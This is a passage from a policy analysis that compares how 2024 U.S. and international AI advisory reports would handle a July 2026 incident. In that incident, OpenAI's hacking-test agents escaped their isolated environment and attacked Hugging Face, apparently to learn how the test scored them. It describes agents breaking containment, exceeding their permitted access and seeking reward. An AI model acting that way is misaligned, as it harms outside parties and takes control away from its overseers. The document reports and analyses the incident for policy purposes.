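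None of this shows that a lobbyist had a passage removed. Companies would have praised a document that offered them money and few rules even if the senators had written it without their help. Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves told the senators about catastrophic risk, though neither asked for the licensing that Bengio wanted. Lobbying by AI companies is also a weak explanation for why poorer countries were left out, or why the House task force postponed the topic of election integrity.

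Lobbying is more likely to have affected what the groups asked for than which risks they named. The senators left release standards to industry, and wanted the risk regime to protect companies' secrets and allow continued innovation. Lobbying could explain those conditions, but so could a sincere belief among the senators that secrecy and speed help American firms. An earlier draft with stronger wording, or a record of a meeting in which a company asked for the change, would be much better evidence of lobbying's influence.

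The interim international report said experts broadly agreed that the systems of 2024 lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, but disagreed about whether later systems would have them. The senators mentioned similar doubts about AGI. Given this scientific uncertainty, a legislator could fairly conclude that it was too early for a law.

Uncertainty did not stop any of the groups from making recommendations on subjects they cared about. In their summary of the forum on work, the senators reported that nobody could predict how fast industries would adopt AI or how many jobs would change, but they still asked for training, a policy framework on displacement and better statistics. The commissioners knew far less about when AGI might arrive, yet they asked for a national programme to build it. Appendix IV leaves AGI off its list of subjects to research, and doubt about the facts is a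 weak reason for that omission, though it is a good reason to choose research over restrictions.

### The July 2026 incident as a test case

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could hack. Many of them escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, an American company that runs a website where developers share models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the attack to these agents, which OpenAI identified about a week after the attack ended. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, also investigated and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents had apparently attacked mainly to learn how the test was scoring them.

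The rest of the comparison is this report's analysis, because the three groups wrote their advice in 2024 and none has said how it would classify the incident.

The senators would probably have put this incident under "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", because the agents were dangerous for their ability to hack. A capabilities-based regime would have given regulators a reason to watch the system before July. But the main legal duty the senators suggested was testing before release, and the harm happened during a test. A rule that protects people only from release onward would have come too late. Requiring more tests might even have given agents more chances to escape, unless the rule also set standards for containing them.

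A lesser-known request in the same section is more relevant. The senators asked committees to explore whether AI companies need an information sharing and analysis centre, a body through which firms in an industry warn each other and the government about threats. Banks and electricity companies already have such centres. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had identified its source, so a shared channel might have helped the two companies connect their evidence sooner.

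The incident also raises the liability question in the Senate roadmap. The roadmap recognizes that "varying degrees of autonomy in AI products" make it hard to decide who is legally responsible, but it asks committees to consider standards for harm to consumers. Hugging Face was a business and had not bought the agents that attacked it, so a law that closely followed the roadmap's wording might leave it without a claim.

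The House task force would first apply its novelty test. Breaking into a company's computers is an old crime, but the main federal law against it, from 1986, punishes people who intentionally gain access without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack. AI has therefore changed the issue enough to leave a possible gap in the law. The attack would count as an accident under the task force's distinction between accidental and malicious uses, although the agents did not fail as a faulty medical scanner does. They were good at hacking and attacked a target that nobody had given them.

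It is harder to say which agency would be in charge. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helps the victims of attacks, but it does not license or inspect AI developers. No regulator is specifically responsible for the training and testing of AI models. Congress could still act on the incident under the House task force's approach, which favors responding to demonstrable harm. It could not have acted on those grounds in June, when an escape of this kind was still a prediction.

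The commissioners would have had little reason to include the incident, because both companies are American and no foreign government was involved. If they did consider it, their rule would have them look at its effect on the American lead over China. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused part of its training for two weeks that summer. Someone who measures risk by that lead would count the pause as a harm caused by the incident, while Bengio would probably have called it a sensible precaution.

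This case also fits poorly into the international report's categories. Bengio's group put cyberattacks under malicious use, since they had human attackers in mind, and loss of control under malfunctions. The incident was a cyberattack with no human attacker. "Malfunction" fits better, because OpenAI did not intend the attack. The attack resembles the reward-seeking that Bengio had described to the senators. It was also a limited loss of control, since OpenAI did not know for several days what its agents had done but then contained them.
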